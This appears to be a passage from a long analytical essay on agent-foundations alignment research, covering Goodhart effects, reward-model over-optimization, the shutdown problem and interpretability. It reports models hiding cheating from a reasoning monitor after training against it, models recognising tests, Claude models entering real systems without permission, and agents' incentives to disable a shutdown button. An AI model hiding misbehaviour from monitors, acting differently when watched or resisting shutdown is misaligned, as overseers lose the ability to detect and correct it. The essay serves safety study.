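A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the shape of this tail decides what happens in the limit. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They consider only options whose score is above some threshold t, and let t grow:

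- If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value returns to its average over all options, as if nobody had selected at all.
- If the tail of the error shrinks faster than any exponential, and there is no upper limit on the true value, the expected true value grows without bound.

Both results assume the error is independent of the true value, and the first also requires a condition slightly stronger than a heavy tail.

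The tail matters because it affects the most likely way to get a high score, such as 10. With standard normal distributions, a true value of 5 plus an error of 5 is about 70 billion times likelier than a true value of 0 plus an error of 10, because each further step from the mean reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. With a heavy tail, each further step reduces it by a smaller factor, so a huge score is more likely to come from one huge error than from a moderate error and a moderate true value.

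A small test can easily miss this. If huge errors occur once in 10,000 options, a tester who runs 100 trials with n = 10 examines 1,000 options and has about a 90% chance of seeing none. More testing would uncover errors that common, but they might instead occur once in a billion options. Unless the tester knows the tail of the error from another source, they can't determine from good results at small n which column of the table applies.

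Designers can remove the heavy tail by capping the score, but this can create another error. Kwa and colleagues point out that actual profits from trading shares are heavy-tailed. A trading program with a capped reward would be penalized equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

### When errors depend on the true value

Independence is a strong assumption, because errors don't always behave like random noise. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier essay on the same work, gave the example of an expert who rates proposals for aligning AI. The expert's ratings may be reliable for ordinary proposals but worthless for one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

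Kwa and colleagues found that a harmless-looking dependence between the error and the true value can ruin the good result. In their example, the true value is standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the proxy is perfect for the best options. But a very high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre option with a big error than from an excellent option, so the expected true value stops growing as the threshold rises. The paper gives its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the mediocre options with a true value near 1 need the least error to pass the threshold. Either way, removing the error outside that range leaves little or no gain where the gain had been unlimited.

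Another reader objected to the word "catastrophic" because returning to the average only puts the developer back where they started, and a company might even find it reassuring that the worst case does no harm. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", where a network loses one skill while learning another, and that the model's independence assumption rules out anything worse than the average.

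When the error isn't independent of the true value, selection can be harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished useless over-optimization from harmful over-optimization. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, constructed an example where large errors occur mostly in options with a low true value. The true value averages 1 and can't be negative. With one of the heavy-tailed errors they allow, options that score above 20 have an average true value of about 0.0025, and this average approaches zero as the threshold rises. When they instead made both quantities normal but correlated, with the true value varying more than the error, selection kept helping.

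### Over-optimized reward models

AI companies face a version of this problem when they train language models on human preferences. They usually collect comparisons between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then optimize the language model to get high scores from this proxy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when developers optimize too hard against a proxy for reward. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and optimized answers against those proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising.

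They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is zero if the optimized model gives every answer with the same probability as the original and grows as the two move apart. If d is its square root, then for best-of-n selection the gold score closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. For example, if the peak comes at n = 1,000, the formula implies that all the benefit will have gone only at n of about 50 billion.

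Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. This is good evidence that a pattern found under weak optimization can sometimes hold under much stronger optimization. But they warned that the pattern might break down once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which the models they tested were too weak to do.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with such errors more selection always helps. Heavy tails could explain it, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. The best text they found in a separate search for unusually high scores was about 1.9 points above average, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. They concluded that the errors were probably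 light-tailed but not independent of true quality. Gao and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may go on rewarding length long after it stops being useful. Kwa and colleagues couldn't rule out a heavy tail, though, because there are far too many possible texts to search them all.

Developers often try to limit over-optimization by penalizing KL divergence, to keep the trained model close to the original. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's reward exceeds any large value t with probability 1/t², so it exceeds 1,000 once in a million answers. If training makes it exceed 1,000 once in a thousand answers, the average reward rises by about 2, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. If training instead makes it exceed a million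 once in a million answers, the average rises by about the same amount, but the divergence is only about 0.00001. The trained model is almost identical to the original by this measure, and all of the extra reward may be error.

Some training methods use preferences directly, with no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found over-optimization in these methods too, and the formula Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning fitted it well. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested a remedy that adds a penalty, called caution, to best-of-n selection. Ordinary best-of-n selection again got better and then worse as n increased, but selection with the penalty kept improving over the range tested.

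Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, come closest to turning the pattern into a law. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part about data has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the developers know nothing about the rest. At best they can pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the maximum of many normal variables grows very slowly. If p = 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling only from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

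Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, as they predicted. But for their smallest proxy, a formula using log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so those measurements alone don't show which formula would hold for much larger M. The proof supports the square root if its assumptions hold. It would not apply if true rewards were heavy-tailed. It also gives an upper bound on the gold score but does not predict how far the score falls after its peak.

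### One generation at a time

Alignment may not require a method that works for arbitrarily capable systems. Developers could align the next generation of AI systems, which would be only somewhat more capable than today's, and use them to help align the generation after that. Each method would then have to work only over a small range of capability.

People keep each other in check fairly well without a deep theory of the human mind, and one reader of Garrabrant's argument about amplification suggested that we might preserve this situation step by step as AI systems improve. Another commenter assumed that one more training update doesn't make a model much better, which seems likely and which developers can check. Most measures that people use in ordinary life are flawed too, but they still work because someone notices when they go wrong and corrects them.

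Gao and colleagues' results for reinforcement learning also support the idea. Their formula for a single round of training is R = d(α − β log d). Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal stages, and train a new reward model on fresh human judgements before each one. The final reward is then

d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is better by βd log k. If developers retrain every time the model has moved a certain distance, and the first stage is beneficial, each stage adds the same benefit and the reward never peaks.

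Garrabrant expects capabilities to grow a lot, so he worries about proposals that aren't robust at every scale. But he doesn't insist on this robustness. He admits that it is very difficult to achieve, and that people may have to depend on systems without it and "be careful not to push them too far". He asks that they at least realize they are doing so.

Developers can be careful in this way only if they know where a method stops working, and gradual progress doesn't guarantee that they will. In the example with rare huge errors, going from 1,000 options to 10,000 cuts the expected true value in half, although the same step would raise it with normal errors. Small steps help only if someone notices the decline and can still reverse it, which is harder if a system can recognize when people are testing it.

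The step-by-step argument also depends on relative scale. Garrabrant replied to the commenter who relied on small training updates that he worried about tasks with two unequal sides, such as producing a plan and finding its flaws. Even if each update changes the model only slightly, the model may improve faster at producing plans than at checking them. The commenter agreed that such tasks were the interesting case, and that assuming only that updates are small would rarely be enough for them.

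The formula for repeated retraining has a similar weakness. It assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, and that human judgements are as reliable in the last stage as in the first. Gao and colleagues could assume this because a fixed gold model supplied all the judgements. But people who use AI systems to do alignment research must judge work they might not have been able to produce. If they pick the proposals that look best to them, they are selecting on a proxy again. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes this as a central disagreement between Wentworth, on one side, and Paul Christiano and Jan Leike on the other. How promising the plan is depends on whether evaluating alignment proposals is much easier than writing good ones.

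I think the objection defeats the demand that every method work at unlimited capability, but developers still need to know each method's limits before reaching them. A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* said that his designs for AI systems that only answer questions are safe at any scale if the system can't get out of its box, and unsafe if it can. He therefore knows which assumption to watch. A developer who knew that huge errors occurred once in 10,000 options could stop at n = 1,000 and get most of the benefit. Nobody yet knows the equivalent number for a method of aligning a more capable successor.

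## Understanding before building, and inspection afterwards

A developer can use a system's design to work out a method's limits and predict how the system will behave before building it, then change the design if they don't like the prediction. A developer can also build the system first, then find out what it does by testing it or studying its internals. Agent-foundations researchers want AI companies to inspect their systems, but they don't expect inspection alone to make a superintelligence safe.

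### Two ways to make an oscillator

Electronic engineers have design knowledge about oscillators. A conventional oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains away. In one common type, the Wien bridge, the frequency is

f = 1/(2πRC),

where R is the resistance and C is the capacitance. An engineer who wants 25,000 cycles per second (25 kHz) and has 10,000-ohm resistors therefore needs capacitors of about 0.64 nanofarads. Doubling the capacitance would halve the frequency, and capacitors that are 1% too large would make it about 1% too low. The engineer knows all this before picking up a soldering iron.

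The evolved radio that Soares and Fallenstein used as a warning came about very differently. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell describe a board with ten transistors and many switches that a computer could set to connect the transistors in different ways. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator without any capacitors, and used a genetic algorithm that tested every circuit on the real board. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded any strong signal, even noise, to give the search something to improve.

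Half of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency kept jumping. These seem to have been the radios, which picked up signals steady enough to pass for an oscillation during each two-millisecond test.

Layzell's test was simpler than the real requirement. It was very short and took place in a room full of computers, so a radio receiver could score well. In this case, inspection with an oscilloscope exposed the mistake.

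Inspection explained much less about the circuits that worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%, and a simulated copy failed to oscillate even when it included all the stray capacitance the real circuit should have had. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working without it.

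The search found ten working oscillators, and Bird and Layzell point out that tighter restrictions would have made the circuits easier to understand but would also have ruled out unconventional designs. Still, anyone who wanted a 50 kHz oscillator would have had to run the search again, because the experimenters learned nothing from the ten successes that could replace the engineer's formula.

### What a detector can tell a developer

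Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligence to find strategies far stranger than the radio, including ones its programmers would never have thought to test for. They wanted a system whose way of reasoning gives it no incentive to try to deceive its programmers, rather than one that tries and fails.

Yudkowsky made a related argument about interpretability in 2022. If researchers can read a moderately capable model well enough to see that it is planning to kill everyone, they can refuse to run it. But they still won't know how to build a more capable model that has no such plan, and a less careful competitor may go ahead with a model of its own. Similarly, an engineer can use an oscilloscope to discover that a circuit is a radio receiver without learning which switches to change.

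Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the premise that real detectors will make mistakes that matter. If one training run in ten produced a safe model, and a detector always recognized it, the developer could simply keep trying until a run succeeded. This would be expensive, taking ten runs on average, but it would work without any theory.

He gave several reasons to expect such mistakes, including that some problems may first appear at dangerous levels of capability, and that a model that understands its situation might behave well because it knows people are watching. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't reach if something breaks in flight. The comparison holds only if it would be impossible to recover from the first serious failure.

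Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept a powerful and useful AI system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that he didn't care how anyone achieved this, as long as there was good reason to believe they had. Inspection would therefore satisfy him if it could justify that much confidence. He doubts that it can, and his most specific reason concerns what happens when developers use a detector to guide training.

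### Training against a detector

An imperfect detector is very helpful when a developer uses it to discard models with bad plans. For example, a detector might catch 90 of the 100 models with a bad plan in a group of 1,000, and raise no false alarms. If the developer discards those 90, only 10 of the remaining 910, or 1.1%, have a bad plan.

Now suppose the developer keeps all 1,000 models and trains the 90 until the detector stops reacting to them. The training can succeed by removing the bad plan, or by changing the model so that the detector misses it. If it removes the plan in 30 models and only makes the detector miss it in the other 60, then 70 of the 1,000 models still have a bad plan, down from 100, but the detector finds nothing wrong with any of them. If the training had removed the plan in 85 models, only 15 bad models would be left, and the detector would give the same reading.

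Yudkowsky concluded that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. How much of each is an empirical question. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalized a model whenever a monitor that read its written reasoning found signs of cheating on programming tasks. After a lot of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but the monitor caught much less of it.

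A rule against manipulation has a similar weakness. Soares and Fallenstein expected an agent penalized for manipulation or deception to look for behavior that falls just outside the technical definitions of those words.

An obvious precaution is to keep the detector out of training and use it only to check the result. Companies don't always manage this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August 2026 report on its own models discloses that training had exposed their written reasoning to grading pressure, "quite a lot" in his words. Even a developer who never trains on the detector may change the training recipe after each alarm and keep the recipe that sets off the fewest. This also selects for models that pass, but much more weakly than training does, because it involves perhaps a few dozen choices rather than an enormous number of small adjustments.

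### The shutdown problem

If training against bad behavior is unreliable, the alternative is to design an agent that has no motive to behave badly. The best-known attempt is work on the shutdown problem. The goal is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when people press a button, without giving it any reason to prevent or cause the press.

Suppose the agent expects a score of N from its ordinary task if nobody presses the button, and a score of S from shutting down if somebody does. If the chance of a press is q, its expected score is

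(1 − q)N + qS.

With N = 100, S = 0 and q = 0.2, the agent expects 80 points. If it can disable the button by losing 1 point, it expects 99, so it will do so. Raising S to 150 doesn't help, because the agent would then do better by getting someone to press the button.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction called utility indifference. Whenever someone presses the button, the agent receives an extra N − S, with N and S worked out separately for each action it considers. Its expected score becomes

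(1 − q)N + q(S + N − S) = N.

The chance of a press no longer affects the calculation. The agent expects 100 if it leaves the button alone and 99 if it disables the button, so it leaves it alone.

Soares and Fallenstein considered this only a partial solution. *Corrigibility* (2015), which they wrote with Yudkowsky and Armstrong, explains two of its faults. One is that the agent has no incentive to ensure that the machines it builds will shut down. Suppose it can build a helper that earns one extra point but ignores the button. The agent builds the helper, because N rises to 101 and the correction makes up for any points lost from the helper running after a press.

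The agent can also have a reason to cause a press, because it still cares about the circumstances in which the button is pressed, even though it no longer cares how likely a press is. Suppose its project is equally likely to go well, for 120 points, or badly, for 80. N is an average over the cases without a press, so if the agent can arrange for someone to press the button whenever the project goes badly, N rises from 100 to 120.

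Stating the requirement exactly let researchers find these faults without building a dangerous agent. But no solution has won general acceptance. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to get itself shut down. He thinks the difficulty is deep, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. He compared training a capable system to accept shutdown with training a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer that 222 + 222 is 555. Thornley's more recent proposal relies on a preferential gap between earlier and later shutdown.

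Even with a perfect formula for an AI's preferences, AI companies would still need a way to get those preferences into a neural network and check that they were there, because they train networks and don't write utility functions for them. For now, a company can train a model to stop when told and then test whether it stops. The results are evidence about how the model would behave in situations similar to the tests.

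### How well inspection works in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published a long argument, based largely on inspection, that its models were safe enough. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for cybersecurity readers, notes that the company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

An important claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects them in all circumstances and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes it deliberately made adversarial, how it trained the models in question, and its tests of their alignment. The argument from how it trained the models comes closest to design knowledge, but it is one of the weaker ones, since Anthropic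 concludes from it only that such a misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

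That judgement supports the agent-foundations researchers on one point, because reassurance that depends on limited capability will stop being valid as models improve. It is weaker evidence about what a thorough inspection could achieve. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's argument but did not examine its models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all of its conclusions.

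Models increasingly suspect that they are in a test, which makes test results harder to interpret. Anthropic's August report listed as a limitation that its models may do this more often than the company believed. In November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, also reports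 more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

Test results could be much weaker evidence if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 tests and sees no bad behavior. If the model acts the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad behavior is below about 0.3%. If the model suspects a test in 96% of cases and behaves differently when it does, only the other 40 tests are informative, and the limit rises to about 7%. The right limit is probably somewhere in between, since a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and may not change its behavior even if it does.

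Inspectors can also miss a problem because they don't search all the relevant records. In four cases, Claude models got into real computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The search left out another set of transcripts, which contained the fourth case, from January 2026. Staff came across that set only in August, while gathering material for METR.

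Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring about those transcripts, but the January case had gone unnoticed for seven months.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Engineers have often managed without a theory. Thomas Newcomen had a working steam engine in 1712, and people greatly improved steam engines before Sadi Carnot published the reasoning behind his limit on heat engines in 1824.

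James Watt found his main improvement to the steam engine by inspection, without a general theory of engines. In the 1760s he was repairing a small model of a Newcomen engine and wondered why it used so much steam. The engine sprayed cold water into a cylinder full of steam, which condensed the steam and let air pressure push the piston down. Watt worked out that about three quarters of the heat went into reheating the cylinder after each stroke, so he condensed the steam in a separate cold vessel and kept the cylinder hot.

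Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that practice has often come before theory. They claim only that certain theoretical insights must come first where mistakes can cost lives. The history of steam power doesn't entirely support even this narrower claim. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people throughout the nineteenth century, and engineers reduced the danger largely through better materials, regular inspections, and rules based on earlier accidents. A stronger argument for putting theory first is that these engineers could study the wreckage and build another boiler, whereas the researchers don't expect anyone to get a second attempt with a misaligned superintelligence.

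Carnot's theory did eventually help designers. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine that came as close as possible to Carnot's ideal. His original plan proved impractical, and he needed years of experiments to get a working engine, but that engine was much more efficient than the steam engines of the time. Diesel knew from the theory that there was a lot of room for improvement and that he would need a much higher temperature to get it, which he could not have learned from Watt's measurements on a Newcomen engine.

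### Pragmatic interpretability

If AI researchers are in Watt's position, they may get further by finding and fixing particular faults than by waiting for a theory. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind came to a similar view in 2025. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why it had turned away from trying to work out everything that happens inside a network. Its members were disappointed with their own and others' progress, and most existing techniques struggled with the behavior that now mattered most, such as how large models act in complicated environments.

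The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows what had gone wrong. These tools try to break a network's activations into separate features that people can interpret. The team spent much of 2024 improving them on technical measures, such as how accurately the features reproduced the original activations, without learning much about whether the features were useful. It learned far more by trying the tools on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few such features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

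Google DeepMind recommends that researchers choose a task where success would be real evidence of progress, such as discovering a goal deliberately hidden in a model. They should try the simplest methods first, even if that just means reading the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to zero, but the model was also much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a pattern in the model's activations that went with this recognition and subtracted it while the model was running. The rate rose to about 8%. The team could therefore discover that the test results had been too favorable without a complete account of the network.

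Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability "probably dead" and sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In the interview, published by 80,000 Hours, Nanda instead recommends combining methods that each add some confidence. One of his favorites is the probe, a simple classifier used to check a model's activations for a particular pattern.

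The value of a portfolio depends on how much its methods differ in which bad models they miss. If three methods each miss 10% of bad models, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one bad model in 1,000. But if 5% of bad models share a property that defeats every method, the combined failure rate can't fall below 5%, however many methods the developer adds. Measuring this overlap is difficult because nobody has a collection of the models that every method misses.

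Some interpretability researchers think the pragmatic approach will also lead to less understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability work now has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, so projects survive if they improve a measurement, whether or not they explain anything. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's announcement, one commenter complained that large parts of AI safety had stopped trying to solve alignment, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from limited improvements, and that such improvements could greatly reduce the risk from AI without solving alignment. Google DeepMind accepts work driven by curiosity, but wants researchers to limit the time they spend on it and then check the result on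 a practical task.

The two sides are sometimes closer than this suggests, because a finding about a model's internals can change how people train it. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal patterns behind character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. They gave a model instructions that encouraged a trait, then instructions that discouraged it, and subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, which they called a persona vector. When they trained the model further on flawed data, its activations tended to shift along this direction, and the larger the shift, the more strongly the model showed the trait.

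They used the persona vector in two ways. Before training, they could compare new training data with the vector to predict which data would strengthen the trait. During training, they added the vector to the model's activations, so the training no longer had to push the network itself toward the trait to fit the data. Once they removed the vector, the model showed much less of the trait, with little loss of general ability. Training did not reward the model for avoiding detection by the vector, as it had with the monitor in OpenAI's experiment.

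This is design knowledge on a small scale, since developers can use it to predict how a model will behave before training it and to identify what to change. A defender of agent foundations would reply that someone has to name the trait first, and that the evidence is correlations in two models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters. Watt had a similar advantage when he looked for the source of the waste in his engine, because he already knew it used too much steam.

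## How to tell whether a finding meets the demand

People can disagree about whether a result, such as the work on persona vectors, is progress toward a principled understanding of alignment. This is partly because supporters of agent foundations have asked for different amounts of understanding, so a finding can meet one version of the demand and fail another.

### Four versions of the demand

In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the arguments for this research into four cases. ("Highly reliable agent designs" was MIRI's name for most of its work on agent foundations.) They found that supporters had sometimes used several cases at once or didn't make clear which one they meant.

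The most modest case is incidental utility, meaning only that the research has some value for safety. Wei Dai, who has written a lot about decision theory, thinks it can help people understand failures caused by an AI system's flawed decision procedure. He doesn't claim that it is more useful than other safety research. He has also warned that such work might make AI more capable sooner, and gave this as a reason he stopped doing it.

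The deconfusion case is more ambitious. People who make it think there is little hope of aligning advanced AI until researchers are less confused about agents and reasoning, but they don't insist that the work produce an exact theory. Demski doubted that there is "a true rationality out there in the world", and worked on agent foundations because he was still confused even after accepting that it might not exist. MIRI took a similar position in its 2018 update, arguing that solving its research problems wouldn't directly show anyone how to build an aligned system, but would give future developers a clear view of the task.

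The other two cases require a precise theory. In the case from precise specification, the theory lets people build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. In the case from prediction, the theory lets people predict roughly what any agent will do, even a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

Rice and Manheim use two symbols from logic to distinguish precise specification from prediction. Let P(x) mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how the AI system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes ∃x P(x) true, meaning that at least one such system exists. Prediction requires ∀x P(x), meaning that P is true for all systems.

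Designing one safe agent is easier than judging whether any given agent is safe, just as an engineer building one bridge can choose a simple shape and familiar materials, while an inspector who judges every bridge must deal with whatever other people built. But a safe design helps only if somebody builds it. If a company reaches superintelligence first by training a neural network, the safe design may come too late to matter.

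Several researchers discussed whether the "for all" version is possible in the comments on *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020), the blog post that became the paper. Kosoy thought it too ambitious, because analysing arbitrary computer code is almost always intractable. She cited Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, which implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do some particular thing. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and launch a missile only if it finds one. To know whether it will ever launch the missile, you have to know whether the conjecture is true, and no single method can settle all questions of that kind. Rob Bensinger of MIRI also doubted that anyone could have a "for all" theory while human-level AI is new.

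Wentworth replied that he was mostly working towards this and expected the problem to be solvable. *The Plan 2025 Update* (2025) still summarises his plan as sorting out fundamental confusions about agency and abstraction.

Wentworth has a particular kind of prediction in mind, which makes his aim less extravagant than it sounds. Rice and Manheim quote his comparison with statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat and pressure by the average behavior of huge numbers of particles. In principle, physicists could calculate everything it covers from quantum mechanics. In practice they could predict very little that way. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody can follow them all, but the pressure p obeys a simple formula:

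pV = NkT,

where V is the volume, N is the number of molecules, k is a constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. If you heat a sealed bottle of air from 20°C to 50°C, T rises from 293 to 323, so the pressure rises by about 10%. The answer is the same for helium. The formula doesn't tell you where any one molecule will be, and it fails if the gas is so dense that its molecules strongly affect each other.

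Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer about every program. A theory of agents could still give approximate answers about agents that meet certain conditions, as the gas formula does for gases. Kosoy said that a theory would need at least some constraints on the agent's design. But such a theory may leave out a lot, as theories in physics do. In the discussion of Wentworth's update, one commenter pointed out that textbooks don't explain which details of methanol's molecules make it freeze at −98°C rather than −96°C, and describe computer simulations instead. If the difference between a safe agent and a dangerous one is a detail of that kind, an elegant theory could miss it.

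Shah raised a different objection to the case for deconfusion research. He doubts that people can build several layers of work on an imprecise theory, and he argued that this research is at least two steps from its goal because it has to improve people's understanding of machine learning before it can improve advanced AI. He made an exception for confusions about AI safety itself, such as the belief that people could always unplug a dangerous system, because correcting such a mistake helps immediately. Ngo was enthusiastic about deconfusion but wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics.

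Kosoy suggested grading the research by the guarantees it could provide. The best outcome would be a mathematical definition of alignment and a practical algorithm, with either a proof that the algorithm meets the definition or evidence as solid as cryptographers have for their codes. Failing that, researchers might prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned and argue informally that a practical one resembles it closely enough. Her example was deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network. Engineers designed it by analogy with Q-learning, a way of learning from rewards that provably finds the best actions under certain conditions, although no similar proof was known for the deep version. The weakest outcome she thought worth aiming for was a rigorous model of every way alignment could fail, with informal reasons to think that an algorithm avoids them all.

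### Six questions for any finding

The researchers have never published an official list of tests for a finding. The six questions in the table paraphrase what the researchers ask for in various texts, and someone else could reasonably divide the same material differently.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do people know exactly which problem the finding bears on? | An exact definition of a problem in alignment, which no obvious cheat satisfies | An exact definition of a related problem, with an informal argument connecting it to alignment | Only a loose word such as "safer" |
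| 2. Is there a reason for it, and not only a pattern? | A proof, or a mechanism that people have tested by interfering with it | An explanation that fits the results but has not beaten its rivals | Only a trend or a fitted curve |
| 3. Do people know where it stops holding? | Stated conditions that people can check on a real system | Stated conditions that nobody can yet check, or only a known range of tests | No stated conditions |
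| 4. Does it survive stronger optimization? | An argument that covers any amount of optimization | Success under much stronger optimization than the finding came from | Evidence at one level only, or a known failure at higher levels |
| 5. Can designers use it to predict the effect of a change before making it? | Correct predictions, written down beforehand, about new kinds of change | Correct predictions about changes similar to earlier ones | Designers have to build the system and see |
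| 6. Is it about agency or optimization in general? | It covers every system that meets its conditions, however people built it | The same result in several very different systems | One system or one family of systems |

The questions about the exact problem and the reason come from Soares and Fallenstein's two-part definition of a formal understanding. The question about limits comes from Yudkowsky's insistence that laws have conditions and from Garrabrant's request that people at least realize when they are relying on a system's weakness. The question about stronger optimization comes from Garrabrant's idea of robustness to scale. The question about design changes comes from Beth, who wanted a sketch of a rocket definite enough that others could work out what it would do. The last question reflects Bensinger's description of the research, quoted by Rice and Manheim, as a search for a "deeper,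 more general, and less brittle understanding of intelligence and optimization".

Carnot's limit on engine efficiency would get a yes on all six questions if engines were agents. Layzell's evolved oscillators would do much worse, because only their target frequency was exact. Bird and Layzell couldn't fully explain the circuits or use them to design others.

The hardest grades to assign are for limits. In the 2020 discussion, Manheim said that a precise theory is valuable because people can calculate how much accuracy they lose when they simplify it, even though they always lose some. For example, a rocket engineer knows that Newton's mechanics is accurate enough at 11 km per second, because the correction from special relativity is around one part in a billion. Someone who has tested an AI system in 1,000 situations knows the range of the tests but can't calculate the error outside it, so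 the finding earns only a "partly".

The four versions of the demand give the questions different weights, so adding up the grades would be a mistake. For incidental utility, a finding needs little more than a clear connection to some problem. For deconfusion, the exact problem and the reason matter most. Someone who wants to build one safe agent needs good answers to the first five questions about that agent but can do without generality, which is essential for predicting any agent. A good answer to one question can also make up for a poor answer to another. For example, if a method fails under strong optimization, developers can still stop in time if they know exactly where it fails and can measure how close they are to that point.

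### How the logical induction criterion works

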